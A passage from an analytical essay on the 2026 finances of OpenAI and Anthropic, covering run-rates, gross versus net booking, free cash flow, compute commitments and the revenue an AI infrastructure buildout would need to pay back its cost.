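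OpenAI's quarterly revenue of $10 billion annualises to $40 billion, so its $50 billion run-rate was 25 percent above its quarterly pace, compared with 5 percent for Anthropic. Rapid growth within the quarter can explain this. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reported on 3 September that OpenAI was on track to exceed $40 billion in annualised revenue. If annualised revenue was $40 billion in August and $50 billion in September, it must have been about $30 billion in July for the quarter to total $10 billion. The July figure seems plausible because it is slightly above the second quarter's pace of $27 billion.

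In early October the Financial Times corrected its reported run-rate for OpenAI from about $68 billion to $50 billion. Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, writes that the newspaper blamed a simple miscalculation. The Nasdaq index fell 1.25 percent, and Oracle, CoreWeave and Nvidia fell by more. Readers could have spotted the error from OpenAI's quarterly revenue, but that figure did not leak until November. Given that revenue, a run-rate of $68 billion in September and $40 billion in August would have meant a run-rate of only $12 billion in July, less than half the pace of the previous quarter.

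Leaks about Anthropic have been more accurate. Wheatley cites an early report of $4.8 billion for its first quarter, and the prospectus gives $4.731 billion. The $16.8 billion that investors heard in October was within 1 percent of the filed amount.

OpenAI's growth has since stalled. Its run-rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If December is no different, OpenAI will book about $12.5 billion for the fourth quarter, or $50 billion annualized, which will close the gap between its two measures.

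The two labs rely on different customers. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, and consumers and businesses each provide about half of its revenue. OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the third quarter, which implies that businesses accounted for roughly three-quarters of its growth. Anthropic got 74 percent of its revenue from more than 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, and the rest from about 40 million smaller customers.

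### Sales through cloud partners

Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud company they already use, such as Amazon or Microsoft, which keeps part of the payment. If the lab uses *gross booking*, it counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and lists the cloud company's share as a cost. If it uses *net booking*, it counts only the part it receives as revenue.

Anthropic books sales through cloud partners gross, while OpenAI books some of them net, and the difference can be large. *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026) gives the example of a customer who buys $1 of usage through a cloud partner. OpenAI counts 20 cents as revenue, whereas Anthropic counts the full dollar.

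American accounting rules allow both methods. The choice depends on whether a company is the *principal*, which controls the service and is responsible for delivering it, or only the *agent*, which arranges the sale. Anthropic regards itself as the principal. OpenAI regards Microsoft as the principal for sales on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, according to The Decoder. The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to regulators.

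OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, accused Anthropic in an internal memo of inflating its run-rate this way. But Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* disputes her claim that OpenAI's measures are close to what a public company would have to report. OpenAI's revenue is not fully net either, because its stated total includes the 20 percent it pays Microsoft, according to The Decoder.

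Two estimates allow a rough conversion between gross and net revenue. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net booking would lower its revenue by 6 to 10 percent, which would reduce $81 billion to between $73 billion and $76 billion. Albergotti's source said in April that gross booking would add up to $8 billion to OpenAI's run-rate, which would raise $50 billion to as much as $58 billion, though the added amount may have grown since. Anthropic's published run-rate is 62 percent higher than OpenAI's, but its lead is about 40 to 50 percent when both companies' revenue is booked the same way.

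Gross booking is the better measure for judging whether AI users can pay for the buildout, because the cloud company's share also comes from users and can help pay for data centres. Net booking is better for judging how much a lab has to spend.

### Counting the user's dollar once

If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company that keeps $10, Anthropic records $100 in revenue. Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. If it paid that $58 to the same cloud company in rent, the cloud company would have $68 in revenue, including its $10 share. The two companies' revenue would add up to $168, though the customer paid only $100.

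The error can arise without any rent. If a customer buys $100 of OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft as principal would book $100 and OpenAI $20, so adding their revenues would give $120 for $100 of customer spending.

Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense was $9.9 billion in the third quarter, and most of it is probably also counted as revenue by its suppliers. This overlap is hard to subtract precisely because the suppliers do not always identify it. Amazon's cloud division had revenue of $46.0 billion in the same quarter, but Amazon does not disclose how much came from Anthropic, Ehsan notes. A safer method starts with what users pay the labs and adds only the revenue cloud companies earn from selling AI services to other customers.

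Some of the labs' customers are AI companies that build products on the labs' models and charge their own users. Adding these companies' revenue to the labs' would again count some of the same money twice. Young companies can also pay the labs with money from investors rather than users.

Anthropic's customer concentration figures give only a rough idea of how much revenue it gets from other AI companies. Its five largest customers provided about 25 percent of revenue, or $8.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, and about 21 percent in the third quarter. Even if all five were AI companies, at least three-quarters of the revenue came from other customers, though these would include smaller AI companies. AI companies can also switch labs. According to Sacra, Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing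 legal product. A switch like this changes each lab's revenue but adds nothing to their combined revenue.

### A combined total

Three other groups of labs are harder to include:

- **SpaceX** develops the Grok models, but it also rents computing power to Anthropic, as Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports. Any revenue figure for its AI unit that includes this rent would overlap with Anthropic's revenue.
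- **Google** sells access to its Gemini models through its cloud business and also builds them into Search and its office software. SemiAnalysis estimates Gemini's revenue from developers in one of its commercial forecasting models. Google Cloud's total revenue is no substitute, because it includes ordinary cloud services and rent from Anthropic.
- **Moonshot and DeepSeek**, two leading Chinese labs, let others download their models. American companies such as Fireworks run Moonshot's Kimi K3 for paying customers, so heavy use of a Chinese model can bring its developer little revenue.

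The total below therefore covers only Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Lab | Q3 2026 revenue | Multiplied by four | Latest run-rate | Cloud partner sales | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | $67.8 billion | $81 billion, 31 October 2026 | Gross | Disclosed, unaudited |
| OpenAI | $10.0 billion | $40.0 billion | $50 billion, end of November 2026 | Partly net | Leaked |
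| **Total** | **$27.0 billion** | **$107.8 billion** | **$131 billion** | | |

The combined run-rate of $131 billion is 6.6 percent of $2 trillion, and annualized third-quarter revenue is 5.4 percent. The booking method has little effect on these percentages. Gross booking for both labs would raise the run-rate to about $139 billion, and net booking would lower it to about $125 billion. Including the missing labs could have a larger effect, but if together they earned as much as OpenAI, the total would still be only 9 percent of $2 trillion.

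These percentages compare revenue at the end of 2026 with spending in 2027. The same run-rate is 11 to 13 percent of the $1.0 trillion to $1.2 trillion of spending estimated for 2026. Even that overstates how much of the year's spending the labs' revenue could cover, because they earned much less at the start of the year. If Anthropic's October pace lasts until December, its recognised revenue for 2026 will be about $53 billion, a third less than its run-rate.

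## From lab revenue to cash that can be invested

Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion, a net loss of about $81 billion and free cash flow of $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its accounts. Free cash flow matters most for Patel's claim because it is the money Anthropic had left to invest after paying its bills.

### From revenue to free cash flow

| First half of 2026 | $ billion |
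|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Cost of serving customers | −2.4 |
| Research and development | −9.7 |
| Sales, cloud partners' shares, administration and other costs | −4.9 |
| **Operating loss** | **−0.7** |
| Stock pay and other non-cash charges, added back | +2.3 |
| **Adjusted operating income** | **1.6** |
| Timing of payments, interest and other items | +2.3 |
| **Operating cash flow** | **3.9** |
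| Capex | −0.5 |
| **Free cash flow** | **3.4** |

The figures from adjusted operating income down come from Tully, who gives $1.62 billion of adjusted income, $3.93 billion of operating cash flow and $482 million of capex. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) is the source for the first two cost lines. The $9.7 billion probably covers all research spending, including salaries. Kahn describes it as computing for research, but Anthropic's entire computing bill was $8.9 billion.

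Most computing spending went to research and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). If serving took $2.4 billion, about $6.5 billion of computing was left for research and other internal work. On that assumption, researchers' pay and other research costs came to about $3.2 billion.

Cloud partners received an estimated 6 to 10 percent of revenue, or roughly $1.0 billion to $1.6 billion, which is probably included in the $4.9 billion of other costs.

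Adjusted operating income leaves out non-cash costs, mainly stock-based pay. Operating cash flow was another $2.3 billion higher. Such a gap commonly comes from customers who pay in advance, suppliers who have not yet been paid, and interest on savings. Advance payments and unpaid bills only shift cash between periods, so Anthropic may not be able to repeat all of the $3.9 billion.

### Why the accounts show an $81 billion loss

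Anthropic has raised money by selling convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. For example, an investor might lend a company $100 on a note that converts into ten shares. If the shares rise from $10 to $30, the note is worth $300. The company records a $200 loss because it owes the investor something more valuable, but it pays out no cash. Existing shareholders bear the cost because they will own a smaller part of the company when the note converts.

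In *AI*, a newsletter essay on the filing, Parekh (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the first-half loss to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Another $8.8 billion came from a related revaluation of agreements to sell notes. With the operating loss of $0.7 billion, these add up to $81.9 billion. Other income, presumably mostly interest, reduced the net loss to $80.7 billion.

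The notes produced further losses in the third quarter. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months, of which $94 billion was an accounting charge tied to financing agreements. The net loss grew because investors valued Anthropic more highly, so it is a poor measure of whether the business can pay its bills.

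### The third quarter's operating loss and adjusted profit

Rijo attributes Anthropic's $567 million operating loss in the third quarter mainly to the $5.0 billion of short-term computing and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity.

Adjusted income excludes donations and stock pay but still subtracts the cost of short-term computing, an ordinary expense. Nolan gives an adjusted margin of 15 percent, or about $2.5 billion. The gap between adjusted income and the operating loss is $3.1 billion, so after subtracting the donations, stock pay must have been about $1.1 billion.

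In the second quarter, adjusted income was about $2.2 billion, a margin of 19 percent. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the two quarters, but adjusted income rose by only about $0.3 billion. Almost all the extra revenue went to extra costs, including $4.3 billion for computing.

### What a megawatt costs and earns

Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a megawatt of AI computing rents for roughly $10 million to $15 million a year, and that Anthropic's revenue has gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. The gap between those figures overstates a lab's profit because the revenue figure counts only the computers that serve customers. He estimates that a lab uses 40 percent of its computing to serve customers, 50 percent for research experiments and 10 percent to develop the models it will release.

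Take a lab that rents 100 megawatts at $12.5 million each:

1. **Revenue:** 40 megawatts serve customers and earn $50 million each, or $2.0 billion.
2. **Serving:** Rent for those 40 megawatts is $0.5 billion, which leaves $1.5 billion.
3. **Research and training:** Rent for the other 60 megawatts is $0.75 billion, which leaves $0.75 billion.
4. **Staff, partners' shares and other cash costs:** These took about 27 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. At that rate they cost $0.54 billion, which leaves $0.21 billion.

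The lab earns four times what it pays for the computers that serve customers, but keeps only about 10 percent of its revenue. Anthropic's adjusted margin was also 10 percent in the first half.

Anthropic's results allow a rough check of Patel's $50 million estimate. He says the company started 2026 with less than 2 gigawatts and will end it with more than 5. If capacity grew steadily from 2 to 5, it averaged about 3.9 gigawatts in the third quarter. Annualized revenue of $67.8 billion would then be $17 million per megawatt of total capacity, or $43 million per megawatt that served customers. The computing bill would be about $10 million per megawatt, at the bottom of Patel's rental range.

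The estimate of revenue per megawatt depends heavily on the share of capacity that serves customers. If that share was 27 percent, in line with the $2.4 billion cost of serving them, revenue was about $64 million per megawatt. Elsewhere in the interview, Patel gives inconsistent figures of $30 million to $40 million and more than $60 million.

He thinks revenue could reach $70 million to $80 million per megawatt by the end of 2027 if the labs are allowed to release their best models. He expects most computing to still rent for less than $20 million per megawatt. But he thinks labs will devote a growing share of their computers to research, because better models could bring more profit later.

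These changes could leave a lab no richer. If revenue rises to $75 million per serving megawatt and rent to $20 million, the lab in the example takes in $3.0 billion and pays $2.0 billion for computing, which is 67 percent of revenue, up from 63 percent. If the lab also cuts the serving share from 40 to 30 percent, computing takes 89 percent of revenue, which leaves too little for staff and other costs. Patel describes serving customers as mainly a way to pay for more training, so a lab that operates this way will never have much free cash.

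### The ratio of revenue to computing cost

Anthropic divides its revenue by its whole computing and infrastructure expense, for research as well as for customers. It calls the result compute efficiency.

| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Computing expense ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Full year 2025 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 0.6 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.08 |
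| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.7 |

Parekh notes that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. The ratio fell because revenue grew faster than computing costs. He reports that second-quarter revenue rose 1,368 percent from a year earlier, while computing costs rose 300 percent.

A lab with a ratio above 1 can still lose money, because the revenue left after paying for computing has to cover all its other costs. Anthropic's other costs were $7.6 billion in the third quarter, or 45 percent of revenue. At that level, it needed a ratio of about 1.8 to break even and fell slightly short. A lab can also raise the ratio by training less, but it may lose customers later as a result.

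The higher price of short-term computing may account for the whole fall in the ratio from 2.08 to 1.7. At the second quarter's ratio, third-quarter computing would have cost about $8.2 billion, $1.7 billion less than it did. Short-term pricing would explain that difference if the $5.0 billion of short-term capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, which implies a premium of a little over 50 percent. That premium is plausible, since SpaceX has charged Anthropic and Google $25 million to $40 million per megawatt, according to Patel, or about two to three times the usual rent. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available.

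### The $900.9 billion of commitments

Cheaper capacity requires long contracts. A *compute commitment* is a contract to buy or lease computing capacity in future years, and some of the money may be due whether or not the lab uses the capacity. Anthropic's commitments total $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule:

| Period | Amount ($ billion) | Average per year ($ billion) |
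|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30 |

The first two periods add up to $451.6 billion over four and a quarter years:

$451.6 billion ÷ 4.25 = $106 billion a year

That is 2.7 times the annualized computing bill for the third quarter. The average falls after 2030 because many contracts will have ended, though Anthropic will presumably sign new ones if it keeps growing.

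Other totals for the same company start at $542 billion. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, includes an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that would start between 2028 and 2031. Tully adds up seven contracts to get $630 billion. Both articles describe the October filing, which came before Anthropic disclosed an overall total. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) warns that several measures in the filing overlap, so adding them would count some contracts twice.

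According to the same article, fixed or minimum purchase obligations rose from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion in the first half of 2026, and leases that Anthropic had signed but that had not yet started rose from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion.

### What Anthropic cannot cancel

About 70 percent of Tully's $630 billion, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. If the same share applies to the newer total of $900.9 billion, Anthropic is bound to pay about $630 billion of it. That would include $316 billion due by the end of 2030, or $74 billion a year.

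The SpaceX contracts may make up much of the rest. Forlini reports that Anthropic agreed between May and October to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029. Either company can end the May agreements on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). If the later agreements have the same clause, SpaceX accounts for nearly two-thirds of the roughly $190 billion that is cancellable by Tully's figures.

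Anthropic's longest commitments are for power and dedicated data centres. Some run for 20 years, with payments that rise every year, while its chip leases with Broadcom run for five. Anthropic could therefore replace its chips three times during a single 20-year contract. Some of these long contracts also require it to pay for fuel at whatever price it reaches.

### The revenue needed to carry the commitments

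The revenue required depends on what happens to the company's other spending:

| Assumption | Revenue needed per year, on average to 2030 |
|---|---|
| Revenue pays for committed computing and nothing else | $106 billion |
| Other cash costs stay at the third quarter's pace, $18 billion a year | $124 billion |
| Revenue is 1.7 times computing cost, as in the third quarter | $182 billion |
| Revenue is 2.08 times computing cost, as in the second quarter | $221 billion |

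The second row is the minimum a company needs to stop using up its savings. It is probably too low, because a lab that nearly triples its computing will also hire people and share more revenue with cloud partners. The third row, $182 billion, is more realistic, and is 2.2 times Anthropic's October run-rate of $81 billion. At that rate, Anthropic could pay the $74 billion a year that it cannot cancel, but would have only $7 billion left for everything else.

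Growth of that size is plausible for a company whose revenue rose 47 percent in its latest quarter, but its costs are far more certain than its sales. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts worth $13.8 billion, a fifth of what Anthropic owes for computing in the following 12 months. According to EconoTimes, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described planning around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile so that the company can meet its obligations if demand is weaker than expected.

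Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to pay two years of commitments at the first year's rate. That was before it completed a stock-market offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026).

### From renting computers to buying them

Anthropic's capex was 3 percent of its revenue in the first half because other companies owned nearly all of the computers it used. It is starting to change this with a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the chips itself instead of renting finished capacity from a cloud company. Tully writes that in some cases it will buy the chips. Anthropic expects capex and lease obligations to make up a growing share of its computing investment.

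Switching from renting servers to owning them can improve a lab's reported profit while worsening its free cash flow. For one gigawatt of capacity, a lab that rents pays $12.5 billion a year at the middle of Patel's range. A lab that owns the servers pays $22.4 billion for them upfront, at Lee and Greenbaum's prices. This example assumes that the owner also pays $3 billion a year for the building, electricity and maintenance, and that the servers last five years.

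| $ billion | Rents everything | Buys the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost in the profit figures | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Cash running costs, first year | 12.5 | 3.0 |
| Capex, first year | 0 | 22.4 |
| Total cash spent, first year | 12.5 | 25.4 |
| Total cash spent, five years | 62.5 | 37.4 |

The buyer saves $25 billion over five years but has to spend twice as much in the first year. It must also pay interest on that money or give up what it could have earned elsewhere. If customers leave, the buyer is stuck with the servers, whereas a lab with a short rental contract can hand them back. The rent includes a payment to the cloud company for taking these risks.

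Free cash flow would fall sharply if Anthropic bought on this scale, because the servers for a single gigawatt cost more than six times its free cash flow for the first half. The fall alone would not mean that the business had weakened.

Leases make free cash flow harder to interpret. Under American accounting rules, payments on an *operating lease* reduce operating cash flow, as ordinary rent does. A *finance lease* resembles a purchase on credit, and most of each payment counts as repaying debt. Those repayments appear in neither operating cash flow nor capex, so the usual formula leaves them out. A lab that moves from cloud rent to finance leases can therefore report higher free cash flow while paying out just as much. For a fair comparison, an analyst should subtract the repayments too.

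Anthropic pays no cash at first for some of its chip rent. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of quarterly payments, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The interest is normally 9 percent a year, and Anthropic adds it to the debt every quarter instead of paying it. At that rate, $10 billion of postponed rent would grow to $15.6 billion after five years. In the meantime, free cash flow looks better because Anthropic is using the computers but has not yet paid the rent.

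### OpenAI spends two dollars for each one it earns

*OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third. Revenue grew faster than the loss, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09. OpenAI therefore spent $2.09 to earn each dollar, while Anthropic spent 85 cents by a similar measure.

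According to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), the adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of stock pay, and including it would raise the loss to $13.5 billion. That is 135 percent of revenue, compared with 160 percent in 2025, when OpenAI's operating loss was $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The improvement is slower than Patel thought possible in August, when he relayed a belief that OpenAI could start making a profit during the third quarter.

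An operating loss is not the same as cash spent, as 金融界 points out, but the two seem close for OpenAI. Its adjusted losses for the second and third quarters total $21 billion, or $42 billion at an annual rate. The company forecasts that it will burn $45 billion in cash this year, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

OpenAI's commitments are also larger than Anthropic's relative to its run-rate. Radar Digital reports that they total $750 billion through 2030. Spread over the four years from 2027, that is $188 billion a year, or 3.8 times OpenAI's run-rate of about $50 billion. Anthropic's commitments average $106 billion a year, or 1.3 times its run-rate.

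Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI raised the computing spending target it gave investors from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July. Over the same months it lowered its projected cash burn to $278 billion, so it was counting on customers to pay for much of the increase.

### SpaceX owns its data centres

SpaceX trains its Grok models in data centres that it built and owns. Like the buyer in the example, it pays for the computers at the start and can then use them or rent them out. Under the May agreements, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. That is enough to rent 375 to 600 megawatts at $25 million to $40 million per megawatt a year, or at least 1,000 megawatts at ordinary prices.

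SpaceX could charge so much because it had finished computers when Anthropic was short of them. Most cloud companies need a signed customer contract before they can borrow to build, so they agree on a price long before they have anything to sell. Patel says SpaceX can recover its investment within about a year. If a complete site costs $40 billion per gigawatt, that is true only if SpaceX charges the top of his price range and running costs are excluded. At $25 million per megawatt a year, recovery takes at least 19 months.

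The 90-day clause makes this income insecure. If Anthropic finds cheaper capacity, SpaceX will have to rent its computers to someone else, probably for less, or find its own profitable use for them.

### The labs' combined free cash flow

Anthropic's first-half free cash flow is $6.9 billion at an annual rate. OpenAI's expected cash burn amounts to negative free cash flow of $45 billion.

| Lab | Free cash flow per year | Share of $2 trillion |
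|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 doubled | +$6.9 billion | +0.3% |
| OpenAI, forecast for 2026 | −$45 billion | −2.3% |
| **Total** | **−$38 billion** | **−1.9%** |

This total excludes SpaceX because its accounts also include rockets and satellites. Anthropic's free cash flow could be somewhat higher by now. If it matched the company's adjusted income in the third quarter, it would be about $10 billion a year, and the combined total would be −$35 billion.

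Together, the two labs have no free cash to invest in the buildout and need about $38 billion a year in outside funding to keep operating. They contribute to the buildout through the rent they pay for computing. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's computing bill alone was $40 billion a year, or 2 percent of the $2 trillion in annual infrastructure spending.

The labs could produce more free cash if they stopped developing new models. Without the estimated $6.5 billion it spent on computing for research and other internal work, Anthropic would have had about $10 billion of free cash flow in the first half. At that rate it would produce $20 billion a year, or 1 percent of the $2 trillion annual infrastructure spending, and probably not for long once competitors released better models.

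## How much revenue a year of spending must bring in

Companies will still be earning revenue in 2031 from computers they buy in 2027, so comparing a year's revenue with the same year's capex is a poor way to judge whether that capex will pay off. The comparison makes the spending look least profitable when it is growing fastest.

Suppose that $100 of computers earns $30 a year after running costs, for five years, starting the year after purchase. That is a return of about 15 percent a year. A company spends $100 in its first year, $200 in its second and $400 in its third. In the third year it earns $90, less than a quarter of that year's spending, even though every purchase earns the 15 percent return. If it keeps spending $400 a year, five years later it will earn $600 a year.

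Comparing today's revenue with older spending is fairer. Goldman Sachs estimates that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX spent $633 billion on AI computing from 2023 to 2025, according to 张's *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？*. By the method below, recovering that sum with a 10 percent return takes about $130 billion a year, close to the two labs' combined run-rate of $131 billion. This does not prove that the early spending has paid off, because the labs have other bills besides computing and some of their revenue comes from computers installed in 2026. But the comparison also leaves out payments from other customers, who use many of the older computers.

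### The payback condition

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, state the revenue that AI infrastructure must bring in each year to be worth its cost:

AI revenue ≥ capex ÷ L + running costs + r × K

K is the capital invested, L is the number of years the assets last, and r is the yearly return that investors require. The first term spreads the purchase price over the assets' life. Running costs include electricity, cooling, staff and maintenance. The last term is the return investors require for tying up their money. The condition covers one year's purchases, so a company that has bought assets over several years has to add up the yearly costs of all of them.

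Suppose $2 trillion of spending consists of $1.2 trillion for equipment that lasts 5 years and $0.8 trillion for buildings and power that last 20. Recovering that money evenly over those lifetimes takes $240 billion + $40 billion = $280 billion a year. A 10 percent return on the $2 trillion adds $200 billion, so the owners need $480 billion in the first year, before running costs. By the start of the fifth year they have recovered $1.12 trillion and need a return on only the remaining $880 billion, which lowers the requirement to $368 billion.

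The annuity formula, which banks use to set equal mortgage payments, turns these falling amounts into a level one. The result is the *capital charge*, the yearly amount that recovers an asset's cost over its life and pays investors their return:

capital charge = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

- **Equipment:** $1.2 trillion × 0.2638 = $316.6 billion
- **Buildings and power:** $0.8 trillion × 0.1175 = $94.0 billion
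- **Total:** $410.5 billion a year

The exact split between computing equipment and other capex has little effect on the charge. Lee and Greenbaum expect computing equipment to take about 65 percent of AI capex in 2027, which would raise the charge to $425 billion. Removing costs that users already pay through chip prices and electricity bills has a larger effect. That leaves only the servers and buildings estimated earlier for 2027, for which the charge is about $300 billion to $330 billion.

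Delays add to the charge because investors also want a return on their money during construction. Each year between payment and opening raises the charge by 10 percent, or about $41 billion a year.

The $410 billion does not include electricity, staff or the labs' own costs. Goldman assumes a gigawatt of capacity costs $836 million a year to run, so 50 gigawatts would add about $42 billion, and the owners would need roughly $450 billion a year in rent. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.7 times its computing cost. If labs rented all the capacity and needed the same ratio, users would have to spend about $770 billion a year.

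That requirement covers only a single year's purchases. If the owners spend another $2 trillion the next year, the capital charge doubles to $821 billion, and after five such years it reaches about $2.05 trillion. The first year's equipment then wears out, so the charge for equipment stops growing. Each new set of buildings still adds $94 billion to the capital charge.

After five years of level spending, the capital charge is about as large as a year's capex, so comparing revenue with capex in the same year becomes a reasonable rough test. In 2026 and 2027, with spending growing by more than half in a year, that test is much too harsh.

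### Varying equipment life and the return

The table gives the yearly capital charge on the same $2 trillion, with buildings and power still lasting 20 years.

| Equipment life | 7% return | 10% return | 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $530 billion | $580 billion | $650 billion |
| 5 years | $370 billion | $410 billion | $490 billion |
| 7 years | $300 billion | $340 billion | $420 billion |

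The yearly charge depends more on how long the equipment lasts than on how long the buildings last. At a 10 percent return, losing two years of equipment life adds $166 billion to the charge, while gaining two years saves only $70 billion. If buildings and power lasted 10 years instead of 20, the charge would rise by $36 billion.

The right return depends on how risky the income is. Anthropic pays 9 percent on its notes to Broadcom, so 7 percent looks low for computers whose rent depends on AI labs. Goldman uses 15 percent, which is similar to what cloud companies already earn. LPL Financial's *Beyond the Numbers* (2026) estimates that an average hyperscaler's cloud business earns a return in the mid-teens, provided its revenue keeps growing quickly.

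### What the published estimates measure

David Cahn, the Sequoia investor who asked where all the revenue was in 2023, has updated his calculation every year since. His answers were $200 billion in September 2023, $600 billion in June 2024, $840 billion in June 2025 and $1.5 trillion in July 2026. Cahn (2026), in *AI’s $1.5T Question*, reaches the latest figure in two ways:

- **From chips:** He takes the yearly pace of data-centre revenue that he expects Nvidia to reach in its fourth quarter. He doubles it to include buildings and everything else in a data centre, then doubles it again because he assumes that cloud companies and AI companies together need a 50 percent margin.
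- **From capex:** He takes about $750 billion of hyperscaler spending on data centres in 2026 and doubles it for the same margin.

The chip method implies Nvidia revenue of $375 billion a year. Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter was already equivalent to $430 billion a year, which would raise Cahn's estimate of the required revenue to $1.7 trillion. He expects this method to underestimate by a growing amount, because it leaves out the rising cost of memory and the chips that Google and others design for themselves.

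Cahn's $1.5 trillion is what users must pay in total over the life of one year's purchases, not each year. Spread over five years, it is $300 billion a year. He adds up his totals for each year's purchases to get roughly $3 trillion for all the capex since the launch of ChatGPT.

Ryan Hammond's team at Goldman Sachs estimates that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Meta will need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even on their spending, Al Bayan reports. For the companies to earn strong returns, users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications.

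Eric Sheridan's team, also at Goldman, has published a more detailed calculation. It covers $1.73 trillion of AI capex in 2026 and 2027 by those five companies and SpaceX. 赵 (2026), in *高盛测算*, gives most of the inputs, and they fit the payback condition closely:

- **Depreciation:** $1.21 trillion of computing equipment ÷ 5 years + $518 billion of land and buildings ÷ 15 years = $276 billion
- **Running costs:** about 41 gigawatts × $0.836 billion = $34 billion
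- **Return for investors:** $129.5 billion after tax, or $164 billion before tax
- **Revenue needed:** about $475 billion a year, or $1.42 trillion from 2028 to 2030

The team calls this a 15 percent return, but it is 15 percent of one average year's capex, $863 billion, rather than of the whole $1.73 trillion. On the whole amount, the return is 7.5 percent. Depreciation will have reduced the assets' book value to a little over $1 trillion by mid-2029, and on that amount the return is about 12 percent. The shortcut still doesn't change the answer much. At a full 15 percent return, the annuity formula gives $484 billion a year, including running costs but ignoring tax.

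Sheridan's team finds that the six companies need about $920 billion in revenue over the three years, or $307 billion a year, even if they earn no return. This is so close to Hammond's $300 billion that by "break-even" he probably means covering depreciation and running costs, with nothing left for investors.

Sheridan's $475 billion equals $11.6 billion per gigawatt, within the $10 billion to $15 billion that Patel gives as the usual rent. Morgan Stanley is more optimistic and assumes that rented AI chips bring in $22.9 billion per gigawatt and earn a return of about 31 percent. Cloud companies can therefore earn an adequate return if current rents last and the computers stay busy.

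Amazon, Microsoft and Google already have $1.69 trillion of signed cloud contracts, more than the $1.0 trillion of revenue that Sheridan's team calculates they need from 2028 to 2030. But 赵 points out that the contracts include some business outside the cloud, and that a considerable share comes from a few AI labs that depend on raising money. If those labs can't raise enough, the cloud companies may not collect everything they are owed.

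Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, starts from what investors paid for shares in the labs. He calculates how much revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need in ten years to justify their valuations of $852 billion and $965 billion. In his main case, investors require a 15 percent return, and each lab's free cash flow rises from −10 percent of revenue to 25 percent. For OpenAI, the calculation works like this:

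1. Revenue of $1.321 trillion in year ten yields $330 billion of free cash flow.
2. If that cash flow then grows by 2 percent a year indefinitely, it is worth $330 billion × 1.02 ÷ (0.15 − 0.02) = $2.59 trillion in year ten.
3. An investor who requires 15 percent a year would pay $2.59 trillion ÷ 1.15^10 = $640 billion for it today.
4. Cash flow during the first ten years supplies the other $212 billion of the valuation.

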